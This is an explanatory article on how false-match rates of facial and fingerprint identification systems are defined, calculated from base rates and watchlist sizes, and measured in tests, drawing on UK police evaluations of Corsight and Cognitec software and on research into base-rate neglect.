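# False-match rates of identification systems: how to measure, publish and judge them, and why they are often missing or out of date

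## What identification systems do and how their errors are counted

An identification system compares a sample of a person's physical features, most often a fingerprint or a photograph of the face, with stored records of known people and reports those that appear to match. Police forces use these systems to spot wanted people in crowds and to identify people on CCTV. Border agencies use them to check that a traveller is the holder of the passport, and casinos use them to spot known cheats.

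An identification system can miss a person whose record it holds, or it can match someone to a stranger's record. The second error, a false match, may send a police officer after the wrong person. The false-match rate depends on what the number of false matches is divided by, so the correct figure for a single system on a single day may be one in a million, one in a thousand or one in two.

### From a face to a match

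Computers have compared faces since the 1960s, when researchers marked points on each photograph by hand and a machine compared distances such as the width of the mouth. Neural networks have taken over most of that work since 2014. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey of the field, divides a modern algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in the image and crops it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A feature extractor, which is a neural network, then turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the template. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people so that two pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people do not. Finally, a comparator treats two templates as points in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance or angle between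 them to produce a single number, the similarity score.

Fingerprint systems follow much the same steps. The template typically records where the skin's ridges end or fork, and the comparator scores how well two such patterns line up.

Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, and the scores are not probabilities, so 0.9 does not mean "90% sure". Patrick Grother's talk *Face Recognition* (2026) lists the scores that several algorithms gave to a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave a higher score, 0.562, which was a failure on NEC's scale. An algorithm from Idemia gave 6,803.72.

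The system reports a match when a score reaches the threshold, a cut-off that the system's owner chooses, often on the vendor's advice. If the score is lower, the system reports nothing. A score below the threshold proves little, because the photographs may show two different people, or the same person with one photograph blurred.

### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

A passport gate performs a one-to-one check, comparing the traveller's live face with the passport photograph to test the identity the traveller claims. Unlocking a phone is also a one-to-one check. The natural measure of wrongful acceptance in these checks is the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly classifies as matches. Apple claims an FMR of about one in 1,000,000 for Face ID, as Grother notes, but warns that false matches are more likely for twins,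 siblings and young children.

A one-to-many search compares a new image, the probe, with every entry on a watchlist (or gallery) of N reference images, without anyone having claimed an identity. Each entry adds another chance of a false match, so an error rate that seems negligible for unlocking a phone may be serious in a search.

Police run these searches in two main ways. In live facial recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist in real time, and officers nearby receive an alert when a score reaches the threshold. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes a still image from an incident and searches a database afterwards. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the British police database for such searches at over 16.5 million facial records. (Some UK forces also let an officer photograph a person in the street and search from a phone.)

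A live system must raise no alert for almost everyone it scans, so it needs a threshold. Criminal investigations usually do not use one, according to the National Academies. The software returns the most similar faces on file, however dissimilar they are, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the right person. If the person is not in the database, the software still returns a full list, and every face on it belongs to someone else.

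*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation by the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, examined the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. With no threshold, the software put the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were on file (99.91%), but it would also return a wrong candidate in 100% of searches for people who were not.

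### Four outcomes, four rates

Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 99,100 people against a watchlist of 1,000 people, with one image of each. One hundred of the people scanned are on the list. The counts below are invented and assume ground truth, meaning that somebody knows who each scanned person was.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 99 (true alerts) | 1 (missed) | 100 |
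| Not on the watchlist | 99 (false alerts) | 98,901 (correctly ignored) | 99,000 |
| Total | 198 | 98,902 | 99,100 |

Four rates follow, and they differ mainly in the denominator.

| Rate | Count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | 99 true alerts | 100 listed people who passed | 99% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | 99 false alerts | 99,000 unlisted people who passed | 1 in 1,000 |
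| False discovery rate | 99 false alerts | 198 alerts | 1 in 2 |
| False match rate (FMR) | 99 false matches | 99 million comparisons between different people | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 99 million is 99,000 unlisted people times 1,000 images, on the assumption that each false alert came from one bad comparison. (The sum leaves out the listed people's comparisons with other people's images, which would barely change it.)

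A vendor can truthfully call this system "99% accurate" because it finds 99 of every 100 people it is looking for. It is also true that the police get one false alert per 1,000 faces, and that, as a passer-by stopped because of an alert might point out, half of the system's alerts are false. Only that last figure directly shows how far an officer should trust an alert. It depends on both the software and the base rate, which is the share of the people checked who are on the list. If the crowd contained ten listed people instead of a hundred, about nine in ten alerts would be false with the same software.

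"Accuracy" is also commonly used to mean the share of all decisions that were right, which here is 99,000 out of 99,100, or 99.9%. This figure is nearly useless for this purpose, because a camera that was switched off would get the same score. It would flag nobody, and so would be right about the 99,000 unlisted people.

Published claims of "more than 99%" accuracy are usually based on the system's misses. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested algorithms as of April 2023. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that the FPIR was 0.3%, or three false positives per 1,000 searches, then counted how many listed people the algorithm missed. Forty-five of 105 algorithms missed fewer than 1% on good mugshots with a gallery of 1.6 million, but only three did so when the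 gallery grew to 3 million and the photographs were at least 12 years apart. The 99% figure was accurate for misses but did not include false positives.

Different denominators have already caused a public dispute. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, evaluated the force's early use of live facial recognition, and the press reported from their work that the system was wrong 81% of the time. The force replied that it erred in one case in 1,000. In Verdict, a technology news site, the privacy advocate Paul Bischoff said the figures differed because the police had divided wrong matches by all the faces scanned, while the researchers had divided them by all the matches reported. MIT Technology Review reported that the 81% came from 42 matches, of which eight were confirmed as correct, and that the force had not shared its own method.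 The 81% counts every unconfirmed match as a mistake, which may be harsh, but no reasonable correction would bring it near 0.1%.

More recent London figures show the same gap at much lower error rates. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, so ten, or about 0.5%, were false. It also gives a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, which is about 1,600 times lower because it must be a share of about three million scanned faces rather than of alerts.

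Official definitions differ slightly on the denominator. The National Physical Laboratory divides false alerts by the number of people who are not on the list. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), guidance for police in England and Wales, divides them by everyone who passes the camera, and treats the result as the same rate. In a crowd the difference is trivial (99 in 99,100 rather than 99 in 99,000). It would matter where a large share of the people checked are on the list, because counting them in the denominator would make the rate look better than it is. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests that the rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios, which the invented system at the railway station would achieve even though half its alerts are false.

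### Why the threshold and the list size matter

Raising the threshold cuts false matches and increases misses. Lowering it does the reverse. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software, against about 180,000 reference images, gives a clear picture of the exchange:

| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for listed people (TPIR) | Somebody wrongly matched, per 1,000 searches for unlisted people (FPIR) |
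|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Each further reduction in the setting finds fewer additional listed people and produces more false matches. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another seven listed people in every hundred, but 2.7% of searches for unlisted people then return a false match. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds less than one more in a hundred, and nearly a third of searches for unlisted people return somebody. (The zero in the top row means that no false match turned up in about 3,900 searches, not that none could.) Quoting the 998 from the bottom row with the zero from the top row would flatter the software, because although both are real measurements, no single setting produces both.

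No single threshold is right for every use. A police force searching for one dangerous suspect may accept many false leads, while a shop that would eject customers on an alert should accept very few. Operators can also change the threshold during a case. Grother outlines a version of the search, which he attributes to the company Clearview AI, in which a first search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing and an optional second search at 42 returns two leads. A false-match figure measured at 45 would not apply to those leads. Thresholds are also not comparable between products, so the 0.6 that POST reports for some British live systems cannot be compared with Cognitec's 0.80.

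List size works through simple multiplication, at least for most algorithms. In NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* the reasoning is that a search for an unlisted person comes out clean only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. If each has the same independent chance of going wrong, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is roughly N × FMR

as long as the FMR is much smaller than 1/N. At the railway station, 1,000 images times one in a million gives the one in 1,000 of the table. With 10,000 images the same software would produce nearly 1,000 false alerts from the same crowd instead of 99. Against 16.5 million images, the size of the British police database, an FMR of one in a million would yield some 16 false matches per search, and practically no search for an unlisted person would come back empty.

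The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applies this scaling to a live system. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the laboratory measured an FPIR of 0.17% with 180,000 images on the watchlist. From that it calculated rates of about one in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 and one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. These two rates are projections from a measurement based on seven false alerts. With the full list and a threshold of 45, the measured rate was 1.2%, or one in 83. The same software on the same test footage can therefore have a false-positive rate of one in 83 or one in 57,000, depending on the threshold and the watchlist size, so a rate published without both is of little use to the reader.

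The multiplication does not work for every system. NIST points out that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and that some of these keep the FPIR constant as the list grows. The FPIR of such algorithms can only be measured in a trial with a full-sized list. This may be part of why the College of Policing says that the number of false alerts depends on the size of the crowd and only "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. Where the multiplication does work, doubling the list adds as many false alerts as doubling the crowd.

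The same arithmetic applies beyond face recognition. NIST also plots FPIR against misses when it tests fingerprint searches. A detector of AI-written text has no watchlist, but it also scores each text, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging one. A teacher might run 1,000 essays, ten of them AI-written, through a detector that catches every AI-written essay and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector would flag the ten AI-written essays and about ten others, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

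## How many matches will be wrong: calculating from the base rate

Before switching on a camera, a police force can estimate how many of its alerts will be wrong. It needs the system's TPIR and FPIR, which a test can measure. It also needs the base rate, which depends on who walks past, so someone has to count or guess it.

### The calculation in people

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera whose watchlist holds 18,000 images, and 20 of them are on the list. That crowd size is realistic, since the National Physical Laboratory estimates that three police deployments on Oxford Street in July 2022 drew 97,000 people in total. Suppose also that the software finds 89% of the listed people who pass and raises a false alert for one in every 5,700 of the others. These are the laboratory's rates for Corsight's live system at a threshold of 55.

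The system should find 89% of those 20, or about 18 people. It should also wrongly flag one in 5,700 of the other 99,980, or about 18 people. The officers get about 35 alerts (17.8 true and 17.5 false, before rounding), and about half of the alerts are for the wrong person.

If only five listed people walk past, the system finds four or five of them, but the number of false alerts stays the same. About four in five alerts are now wrong, even though the software has not changed.

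| Listed people among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 178 | 17.5 | 9% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 17.5 | 91% |

These are averages, and real days would scatter around them. The FPIR is itself uncertain, because it rests on seven false alerts. If the true rate were half or double the laboratory's figure, the share of wrong alerts with 20 listed people would be about a third or about two thirds. (London's live alerts in 2024–25 were wrong far less often, about one time in 200, which can happen where listed people are more common in the crowd or the FPIR is lower.)

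### The same calculation as a formula

Dividing each count by the size of the crowd gives a general formula. With p for the base rate,

False discovery rate = (1 − p) × FPIR ÷ [p × TPIR + (1 − p) × FPIR]

The numerator is the share of the crowd that sets off a false alert, and the denominator is the share that sets off any alert, true or false. In the example, p is 20 in 100,000, or 0.0002. The share for false alerts is 0.9998 × 0.0001754 = 0.0001754, and the share for true alerts is 0.0002 × 0.89 = 0.000178. Dividing 0.0001754 by their sum gives 0.496, shown as "half" in the table.

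This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, use a version in odds that is easier to do in one's head:

true alerts ÷ false alerts = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [TPIR ÷ FPIR]

For the Corsight figures, TPIR ÷ FPIR is 0.89 × 5,700, or about 5,070. An alert is therefore strong evidence that a passer-by is on the list, multiplying the odds by about 5,070. For a random member of this crowd, those odds are one to 4,999 before an alert, so they are about even after one. For only one alert in ten to be wrong, the crowd would have to contain about 177 listed people, and for one in a hundred, about 1,900.

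The odds version also makes it plain which improvements are worth having. If the software found every listed person instead of 89% of them, 47% of the alerts would still be wrong. Halving the FPIR would bring the share down to 33%. An operator can get a larger reduction than that by moving the threshold, as the laboratory's rates for a list of 18,000 show when applied to the same crowd with 20 listed people in it:

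| Threshold | FPIR | True alerts | False alerts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 in 830 | 18.8 | 120 | 87% |
| 50 | 1 in 1,900 | 18.3 | 53 | 74% |
| 55 | 1 in 5,700 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 in 20,000 | 17.3 | 5 | 22% |

Going from 45 to 60 loses one or two true alerts and removes about 115 false ones. (The figure for 60 comes from only two false alerts, so it is the least certain.)

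### What a shorter watchlist does

Suppose the force cuts its list from 18,000 images to 1,800. The FPIR falls to one in 57,000, and the crowd of 100,000 now produces about 1.8 false alerts instead of 17.5. But if the force cut the list without considering who was likely to pass by, the number of listed people in the crowd also falls tenfold, from 20 to two. The system finds 1.8 of them, so about half the alerts are still wrong.

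The reason is that each image on the list can produce a true alert, if the person it shows walks past, or a false alert, if a stranger who looks similar does. In the example, an average image produces about one true alert and one false alert per thousand crowds of this size, and removing the image removes both. In the odds formula, p and FPIR both shrink in proportion to the list, so the list size cancels out.

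The cut spares about 16 strangers a false alert, but the police also miss 16 people they wanted to find. Cutting selectively works much better. If the force removed 16,200 people who were never going to be on Oxford Street and kept the 20 who were, it would still get 17.8 true alerts, with 1.8 false ones, and only 9% would be wrong. Padding the list to 180,000 with people who have no connection to the area would give about 175 false alerts for the same 17.8 true ones. By this reckoning, a person belongs on the list if they are more likely to turn up than a stranger is to be mistaken for them, though a force may reasonably accept worse odds when the person is dangerous.

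### Where proportional scaling breaks down

Dividing the FPIR by ten when the list shrinks by ten is an approximation. Multiplying out the exact formula, 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, shows what the approximation leaves out:

FPIR = N × FMR − [N(N − 1) ÷ 2] × FMR² + …

The first term is the proportional rule. The next term corrects for searches in which two images match falsely, because N × FMR counts those searches twice. While N × FMR is small, such searches are rare and the correction is negligible. When N × FMR reaches 20%, the proportional rule overstates the FPIR by about a tenth.

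To go from a measured list to one c times as long, the exact version is 1 − (1 − FPIR)^c. Starting from one in 5,700 at 18,000 images, it gives:

| Images on the list | FPIR by simple proportion | FPIR by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 0.175% | 0.175% |
| 1.8 million | 1.75% | 1.74% |
| 18 million | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| 180 million | 175% | 83% |

The 175% means that the average search would return 1.75 strangers. It can't be the share of searches that return a stranger, because a share can't exceed 100%. The number of strangers returned keeps growing in proportion to the size of the database even when the FPIR is close to 100%, so for a very large database the FPIR alone understates how many innocent people come up.

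Scaling a high rate down to a smaller list causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Cognitec's software wrongly matched 32.6% of unlisted people with a threshold of 0.70 and a list of about 180,000 images. Dividing by ten gives 3.3% for a list of 18,000 images, but the exact formula gives 3.9%.

Both versions assume that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true. In the Corsight test, the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from three of the 401 volunteers, who presumably looked like someone on the list and triggered alerts on repeated walks past the camera. Lists also contain duplicates. The National Physical Laboratory's 180,000 images were of only about 116,000 people, and a second photograph of a person tends to match the same strangers as the first. Both effects make the FPIR grow more slowly than the formula predicts. It would grow faster if new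 images resembled the local crowd more closely than the old ones did.

The laboratory assumes that the TPIR stays the same when the list grows or shrinks. This is reasonable for a live system, because whether a listed person's own photograph scores above the threshold does not depend on how many other photographs are on file. In a search without a threshold, however, the right photograph must score higher than all the others, which is less likely when the list is longer.

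### The scaling law for large populations

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, worked out how to predict that effect from a small test. They measure correctness, the share of people a method matches to the right record in a gallery of n people.

They begin with identification from exact facts, such as a date of birth and a postcode. If four people in the gallery share the same facts, a guess among them is right one time in four. Correctness therefore depends only on how many people share each combination, and these groups get larger as the gallery grows. The researchers model the group sizes statistically with two parameters. Entropy measures how much the facts distinguish people on average, and what they call tail complexity measures how many rare combinations there are. Their formula calculates correctness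 from these parameters and the gallery size, n, so they can fit the parameters to results from small galleries and forecast the result for a large one. For example, if a method identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 is about 21%.

Two photographs of the same face are never identical, so faces do not fall into exact groups, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory is not guaranteed to hold for them. They still tested the same curve on 476 sets of results, fitting it to galleries up to a tenth of the full size and comparing its forecast with the result for the full gallery. The typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact facts, 3.6 for records such as shopping baskets, and 10.2 for machine-learning methods, which include face recognition. That last margin is wide, but the alternatives did worse, with an exponential curve off by 17.5 points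 and a polynomial by 26.2.

Among 100 people, Google's FaceNet, an early neural-network system for face recognition, was about as accurate as a program that identifies authors from their writing. The author-identification program's accuracy fell quickly beyond a few hundred people, but FaceNet's held up well as the gallery grew. In a gallery of all 7.53 billion people in the world, FaceNet is forecast to correctly identify 62% of them from a single photograph. The measurements stopped at one million faces, so this forecast extrapolates by a factor of about 7,500. When Rocher and colleagues tested forecasts over a factor of 1,000, the typical error for machine-learning methods was 23 points, so the 62% is uncertain by at least that much.

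In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) apply the finding to policing. The best algorithms score up to 99.95% in standard tests. Those tests use galleries of up to 12 million faces, but some systems in use search hundreds of millions, and they argue that accuracy could fall much further at that scale. FaceNet's slow decline suggests that accuracy in ranking the right person may fall only modestly. False matches for people who are not on file are a bigger worry, because their number grows almost in proportion to the size of the gallery. The scaling law does not cover these matches, because the person searched for was in the gallery in all of its tests.

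### When the suspect is probably on file

The crowd example may not apply well to ordinary investigations, in which a detective has a picture of one suspect. Many suspects have been arrested before, so the chance that this one is in the database may be one in two rather than one in 5,000.

The arithmetic bears the detective out up to a point. Even odds multiplied by 5,070 leave about one wrong match in 5,000. The base rate still counts for as much as it did, but it is now high enough to work in the detective's favour. The trouble is that the 5,070 belongs to a short list and a strict threshold, and police databases are long and investigators often use no threshold. The measured rates for Cognitec's software give the following shares of wrong matches against about 180,000 images:

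| Setting | 9 in 10 suspects on file | 1 in 2 on file | 1 in 10 on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.80 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Threshold 0.70 | 3.5% | 25% | 75% |
| No threshold | 10% | 50% | 90% |

For searches without a threshold, the table counts only the top candidate. The bottom row is the share of suspects who are not on file. A search that always returns somebody does not show whether the suspect is in the database, so the number of wrong matches depends on the base rate and on the person who reviews the candidates.

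The false-match rate also depends on the size of the database. If the exact scaling formula holds for this software, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 2.7% to about 92% with 16.5 million images. With half of suspects on file, about 48% of the searches that returned a match would then return a wrong one, which is hardly better than using no threshold. A stricter threshold, such as the 0.90 at which the laboratory saw no false matches, would reduce false matches.

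The objection also depends on knowing how many suspects are on file. A force could check how often the culprit's photograph was already in the database in solved cases, but this would probably overstate the figure, because culprits whose photographs are on file are easier to catch. The detective is right that a search for a likely suspect starts from much better odds than a scan of a crowd. But how much better has to be measured, and it would be a mistake to assume that the odds are good because the system returned a match.

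### Why most people get it wrong

This mistake is called base-rate neglect, and experiments have long documented it. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues questioned 60 people at Harvard Medical School: 20 attending physicians, 20 house officers and 20 fourth-year students. The participants were told that one person in 1,000 has a disease and that the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. They were then asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease, if nothing is known about their symptoms. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy would test positive, so the answer is about one in 51, or 2%. According to Tversky and Kahneman, 11 of the 60 got it right. Almost half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%.

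Cosmides and Tooby (1996) point out that 2% is correct only if the test detects everyone who is ill and the person tested is a random member of the population. This is a medical version of the detective's objection, and it is fair. But the popular answer, 95%, would be right only if about half of the people tested were ill.

In the taxicab problem, a non-medical example, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. The chance that the cab was Blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. When people are given this problem, both the most common answer and the median answer are 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and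 ignores the proportions of Green and Blue cabs.

People do use base rates in some cases, however. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everybody correctly answered 15%. When they changed the story so that the companies were the same size but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell to 60%, apparently because the base rate now suggested that Green drivers were more likely to cause accidents. When Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a vaguer clue, that the cab had an intercom, the median was 48%. People seem to ignore the base rate when they have specific evidence about the individual case and the base rate looks like a mere statistic. A face match is highly specific evidence, and the number of wanted people in a crowd is a mere statistic, so we have reason to expect the same error with face matches.

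People solve base-rate problems more often when the numbers are given as counts instead of probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 such problems, including the taxicab problem. Each student saw every problem twice, a week apart, once in probabilities and once in what are now called natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group. An example of natural frequencies is "Eight of the ten women with breast cancer test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without it." Adding the two counts shows that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, whereas the version in percentages requires the whole formula. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact and the student's working led to it. Students solved 16% or 28% of the problems with probabilities and 46%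 or 50% with natural frequencies, depending on how much of the calculation was already done for them.

Later work has confirmed the error and shrunk the cure. A Harvard team repeated the 1978 question word for word in 2014, as Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports. Fourteen of 61 physicians, other hospital staff and students answered correctly, and the most common answer was again 95%. In a much larger survey, which *Statistical Illiteracy in Residents* describes, 12% of 4,713 American trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered two basic questions correctly, one on what a positive mammogram means and one on the statistical measure called a p-value. (Since a wrong answer to either question counted as a failure, more than 12% may have understood the mammogram.)

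Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians reached the right answer with natural frequencies. But Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled many such experiments and found that, on average, 4% of participants answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of those who failed had converted the frequencies back into probabilities, the method they had learned at school, and then got stuck.

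All of these experiments used written puzzles. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think people are good at learning from cases they meet one after another, so a police officer who finds out how each alert turned out might learn how far to trust the next one. A councillor or a journalist reading a published error rate has no such experience. The National Physical Laboratory suggests that "1 in 5,700" is sometimes easier to grasp than "0.017%". That is probably so, but a reader would still need the base rate, the TPIR and the formula to work out the share of alerts that are wrong, and the experiments suggest that most would not manage it. It is safer for the publisher to do the calculation and, where the base rate is a guess, to do it for more than one guess. For example, in a crowd of 100,000, 18 of 35 alerts are expected to be wrong if 20 listed people walk past, and 18 of 22 if only five do.

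## Measuring the false-match rate in a controlled test

A police force cannot work out its system's TPIR or FPIR from an ordinary deployment, because it does not know who most of the passers-by are and so cannot tell when the system misses someone on the watchlist. Testers instead send people they know past the camera and record which of them set off an alert.

### The Corsight test, step by step

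In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published its evaluation of Apollo 4, the software from the Israeli company Corsight that Essex Police uses for live facial recognition. The video used in the evaluation was nearly four years old. The Metropolitan Police had collected it in 2022 to test NEC's rival product, and reusing it lets police forces compare the two products on the same material.

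The organisers had recruited 401 people from agencies that supply extras and from the police cadets. They were aged from 12 to 76 and included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people, with men and women in nearly equal numbers. Each posed for a custody-style photograph, facing the camera under even light. The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 real custody photographs to fill out the watchlist, roughly 30,000 for each combination of the three ethnic groups and two genders.

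The recruits joined the crowds at five real police deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Each recruit walked past the cameras about ten times, and somebody scanned a barcode on their badge for every walk. The log of these 3,988 walks is the ground truth. Recruits could chat and wear sunhats or sunglasses, but were told not to look down at their phones.

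The laboratory then ran the video through Corsight's software twice. In the first run, the watchlist held the recruits' photographs as well as the 180,000 others, so every walk should have produced an alert for the right person. The share that did is the TPIR. In the second run, the watchlist did not include the recruits' photographs, so any alert for a recruit was false. The share of walks that produced a false alert is the FPIR. The laboratory discarded all alerts for the roughly 132,000 members of the public in the footage because it could not tell which were right.

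Both runs used a very low threshold, 35, and saved the best score from each walk. The laboratory could then count the alerts that any higher threshold would have produced, without rerunning the video.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR with 180,000 images | False alerts | Recruits who set them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 | 10 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 | 3 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 | 1 |
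| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

No false alert scored above 61. Below that, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the FPIR.

A watchlist of 180,000 is far longer than any British police have used on the street, but it makes rare errors common enough to count. The laboratory projects a rate of one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800 images at a threshold of 55. If it had tested with the shorter list, it could have expected 0.07 false alerts from all 3,988 walks, and would almost certainly have seen none.

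### What seven false alerts can show

The laboratory also broke down its results by ethnicity and gender:

| Group | Recruits | TPIR at 55 | FPIR at 50 | FPIR at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 88% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 51 | 94% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Asian women | 53 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 92% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| White women | 82 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 86 | 86% | 0% | 0% |

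At a threshold of 50, the differences in FPIR were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce gaps so large. At 55 the differences were not significant, and above 61 there were no false alerts to compare.

The 0.83% rate for Black women at 55 comes from one person, who set off all five alerts in 600 walks (60 women walking ten times each). The other two alerts in the test came from one Black man and one Asian man. Without that woman, the rate for Black women would have been zero and the FPIR for the whole test would have been 0.05% instead of 0.17%. A second person like her would have nearly doubled it. The test is therefore much smaller than 3,988 walks suggests for estimating how often strangers trigger false alerts, and a proper confidence interval would have to allow for that.

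The lack of a significant difference at 55 is therefore weak evidence that the software treats the groups equally. The results at lower thresholds, where there are more errors to count, suggest that it does not. At a threshold of 40, the FPIR was 10.24% for Black women, 0.35% for white men and 0.24% for white women. The same ratios may not hold at 55, but the few alerts there give no reason to think that the disparity disappears.

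The laboratory nevertheless calls the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55. It defines a system as equitable if the differences between groups are either not statistically significant or too small to matter in use. It judges the second condition by the College of Policing's suggested limit of one false alert per 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 images on the list, the projected rate for Black women is one in 375, so the software fails. With 1,800 images the rate is one in 3,700 and the software passes, although Black women are still more likely than other people to set off a false alert, by the same factor as with the longer list.

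This is a reasonable way to judge the harm from a particular deployment, but the first condition makes the same software more likely to be judged equitable in a smaller test. When a tester recruits fewer people, there are fewer false alerts, so any difference is less likely to reach statistical significance.

### The Cambridge trial

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested Corsight's live facial recognition software on the street in February 2025. During a real deployment in Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with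 89% in the laboratory.

False alerts were very rare in this trial too. Four of the six involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. The Cambridge report, quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, describes the imbalance as unlikely to be due to chance alone, but "suggestive rather than conclusive". If false alerts were spread randomly across the observations, at least four out of six would involve Black people about 3% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the six alerts were independent. There were about 12 observations per actor, and if one actor set off several of the alerts, as happened in the laboratory's test, the imbalance is much weaker evidence of bias.

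The gap between 51% and 89% is harder to account for. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public bodies in Essex, suggested that the force talk to both teams together to find out why their results differed. The set-ups offer some likely reasons:

- The laboratory tested the software on recorded video. The Cambridge team tested a whole working system, including the van, the position of its cameras and the weather in February.
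- The laboratory's recruits had instructions not to look down at their phones. The Cambridge team wanted to reproduce real conditions and studied the effect of partly hidden faces.
- The laboratory's watchlist photographs of the recruits were sharp and only hours old.
- Location and lighting matter even within one test. The laboratory's TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, and all of its filming days were bright and sunny.

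The length of the watchlist is an unlikely reason, since it hardly affects the TPIR of a live system and the laboratory's list was extremely long. Camera position and hidden faces seem the most likely reasons, but separating their effects from those of other factors would require running the same version of the software on footage from both places.

The difference affects the share of alerts that are wrong as well as the number of misses. In the earlier example of a crowd of 100,000 with 20 listed people, half of the alerts were wrong at a TPIR of 89%. At a TPIR of 51%, the system finds ten of the 20 instead of 18. The number of false alerts stays the same, so 63% of the alerts are wrong.

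### Two findings on bias that are closer than they look

The Cambridge team found that the system was significantly more likely to identify listed people if they were Black. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments, puts the gap at about ten percentage points in *Equality impact assessment* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory also found a higher identification rate for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%), but reported that the variation among its groups was not statistically significant.

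These results are compatible. The laboratory tested all six groups at once, which can easily miss a difference between two of them. Calculated from its published averages and standard errors, the gap between Black men and white men is about three times its standard error, and chance rarely produces a gap that size between two groups chosen in advance. However, nobody chose these two in advance, and more Black recruits attended on the day with the best results. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

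This gap affects people on the watchlist. A wanted man is more likely to be caught if he is Black, and Bland told Wilding and Booth that this warranted further investigation. The gap in false alerts affects everyone else, and changing the threshold can narrow one gap while widening the other. In the laboratory's results, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 narrows the gap in TPIR between Black and white men from about eight percentage points to four or five. It also raises the FPIR for Black women from 0.83% to 10.24%, while the rate for white men rises only from zero to 0.35%.

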